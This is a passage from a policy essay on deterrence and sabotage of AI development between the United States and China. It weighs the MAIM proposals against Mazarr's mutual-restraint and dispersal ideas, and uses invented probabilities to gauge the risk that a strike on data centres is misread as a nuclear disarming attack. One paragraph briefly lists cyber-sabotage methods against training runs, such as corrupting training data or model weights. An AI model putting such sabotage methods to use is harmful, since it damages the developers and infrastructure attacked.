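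Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about what would provoke sabotage, pointing out that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Vagueness may make a rival more careful, but it also makes it harder for duty officers to recognise a strike for what it is. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to clear up misunderstandings, and if talks fail, they think a rival will learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. That might work for a cyberattack followed by weeks of diplomacy, but a missile salvo would give the target only minutes to work out which line it had crossed.

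A ladder would also be open to abuse. A government planning a disarming strike could complain about a training programme for months and sabotage it a few times, so that its missiles would look like the next step.

### Striking slowly, striking little, or not using missiles

An attacker can make each salvo look less like a disarming strike by spreading the campaign over time. The table divides 320 weapons aimed at 40 sites into daily waves. The chance that one wave leads to a fatal mistake is taken from the invented probabilities in the earlier worked example, assuming that eight missiles carry the same risk as five.

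| Waves, one a day | Weapons per wave | Average extra time a site keeps running | Chance of a fatal mistake per wave | Total, if the chance stays the same | Total, if it halves after each wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 40 | 3.5 days | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| 40 | 8 | 19.5 days | 0.5% | 18% | 1% |

Spreading the attack over many waves would reduce the total risk mainly by letting the target learn from one wave to the next. After a few days of conventional explosions at data centres, officers would have good grounds for expecting more of the same. Without that learning, the total risk would hardly fall, because 40 small chances of a mistake add up to almost as much as one large chance. The attacker could help by repeating a true assurance, such as Acton's suggested announcement that no aircraft carry nuclear weapons, for as long as it remains true. One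 stray missile hitting a command post could undo the expectation that the attacks will stay limited to data centres.

Slowing the campaign seems to reduce its direct effect only slightly. In the slowest version, the average site runs for less than three weeks longer, which matters little if the campaign delays AI by a year but a great deal if the developer is a month from its goal. The greater drawback is that the defender has more time to protect its remaining sites and retaliate. A slow campaign suits an attacker that is confident it can still reach its targets on the fortieth day.

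An attacker could also hit only a few sites. By the earlier estimate, the five largest American sites hold 17 per cent of the country's AI compute. Hitting each with eight weapons would take 40 in total, few enough for officers to doubt that their silos were in danger. But at the growth rate assumed earlier, the United States would replace the lost compute in about two months. The strike would therefore be mainly a threat of further strikes, and it would work only if the American government gave in.

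Better information could make a small strike more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to separate projects that try to build superintelligence from data centres that serve ordinary customers, so that states can spare those data centres. An attacker that knew where the dangerous project ran could leave most of the country alone. But the government under attack could then move the project into the data centres the attacker had spared, and the list of targets would grow again.

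Using only cyberattacks avoids the warning centre's problem almost entirely, because no missiles appear on its screens. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest corrupting training data or a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), interfering with the software that handles faulty chips, and disrupting cooling or power. Large training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, so a developer might not notice the sabotage. Hidden damage can delay a developer longer than an open shutdown, because a developer that discovers it late has to go back to the last version it trusts and loses the training done since.

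A developer that mistakes secret cyber sabotage for a software bug learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate and tries again. An open attack would make those limits clear, but it would also show the developer which weaknesses to repair. A government that doubts it can keep finding new weaknesses has a reason to keep its missiles ready. Cyber sabotage therefore makes a missile campaign less likely but no easier to recognise.

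### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects planning such attacks at all. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each make its AI industry and society more resilient to attacks and accidents. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making peace depend on both countries being ready to strike first, rather than on neither being able to gain from doing so.

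Much of the disagreement is about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, with progress quick in some fields and slow in others, so that no single moment forces a rival to choose between attacking and submitting. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence within months or years. The promise would be fairly easy to keep if Mazarr is right, but under the greatest strain when it mattered most if Hendrycks and Khoja are. Mazarr accepts that promises alone cannot remove the mistrust between the two countries.

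If a state broke a promise not to attack data centres, its attack would be easier to mistake for a disarming strike. Under MAIM, officers who saw missiles coming would have been told for months to expect an attack on data centres. After years of mutual assurances, they would have less reason to think data centres were the target. In the worked example with 600 missiles, raising the starting odds of a disarming strike from 1 to 4 to even odds raised its final probability from 7 per cent to 23 per cent. Restraint could still be a much safer policy if it made an attack sufficiently less likely.

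### Dispersal makes a strike less likely and harder to recognise

Mazarr's recommendations include dispersing AI infrastructure to make it more resilient, which raises the same problem more acutely. A government with 125 sites has less to fear from losing any one of them than a government with 40, and a rival has less to gain from attacking. But a rival that attacked every site with eight weapons would send 1,000 weapons at 125 sites, compared with 320 at 40. In the worked example, that increase raised the officers' suspicion of a disarming strike from 20 per cent to 60 per cent before they knew where the missiles would land.

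The overall danger is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the target fatally misreads it. If the risk of a fatal misreading rises in proportion to the officers' suspicion, dispersal from 40 sites to 125 makes each attack three times as dangerous. Dispersal then lowers the overall danger only if it makes an attack less than a third as likely.

Whether dispersing compute could prevent an attack depends on the attacker's arsenal. Even if China converted all of its roughly 409 intercontinental missile warheads to conventional explosives, they would cover 51 sites at eight per site. Spreading American compute across more sites than that would leave more of it standing, and China could not enlarge its first salvo in response, so it would have less and less reason to fire. The United States is less limited, since 50 of its 76 B-52s could in principle carry 1,000 conventional cruise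 missiles. If China dispersed its compute to 125 sites, the result might therefore be a larger American attack rather than none.

A country is in the worst position when it has enough sites to require an enormous salvo but not enough to make the attack hopeless. A country that disperses its compute has to pass through that stage, and building the new sites takes years. A rival watching the construction might decide to attack while it still could.

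Some forms of resilience add few or no targets. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A government that trusted such defences would have less reason to bomb the data centres that support those weapons, and building the defences adds no AI sites that a rival would have to hit. Extra copies of a trained model and a store of spare chips would shorten recovery, although an attacker that knew of the store would aim at it too.

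A country that disperses its compute can also help its own officers interpret an attack by giving its warning centre a full list of AI sites. Mazarr wants to conceal some of these sites from rivals, but the list doesn't have to be published. The country would have to keep it up to date, because private companies own most of the buildings and open new ones every month. If a data centre is missing from the list, officers looking at a predicted landing area that contains it will see only empty land, or the military base next door.
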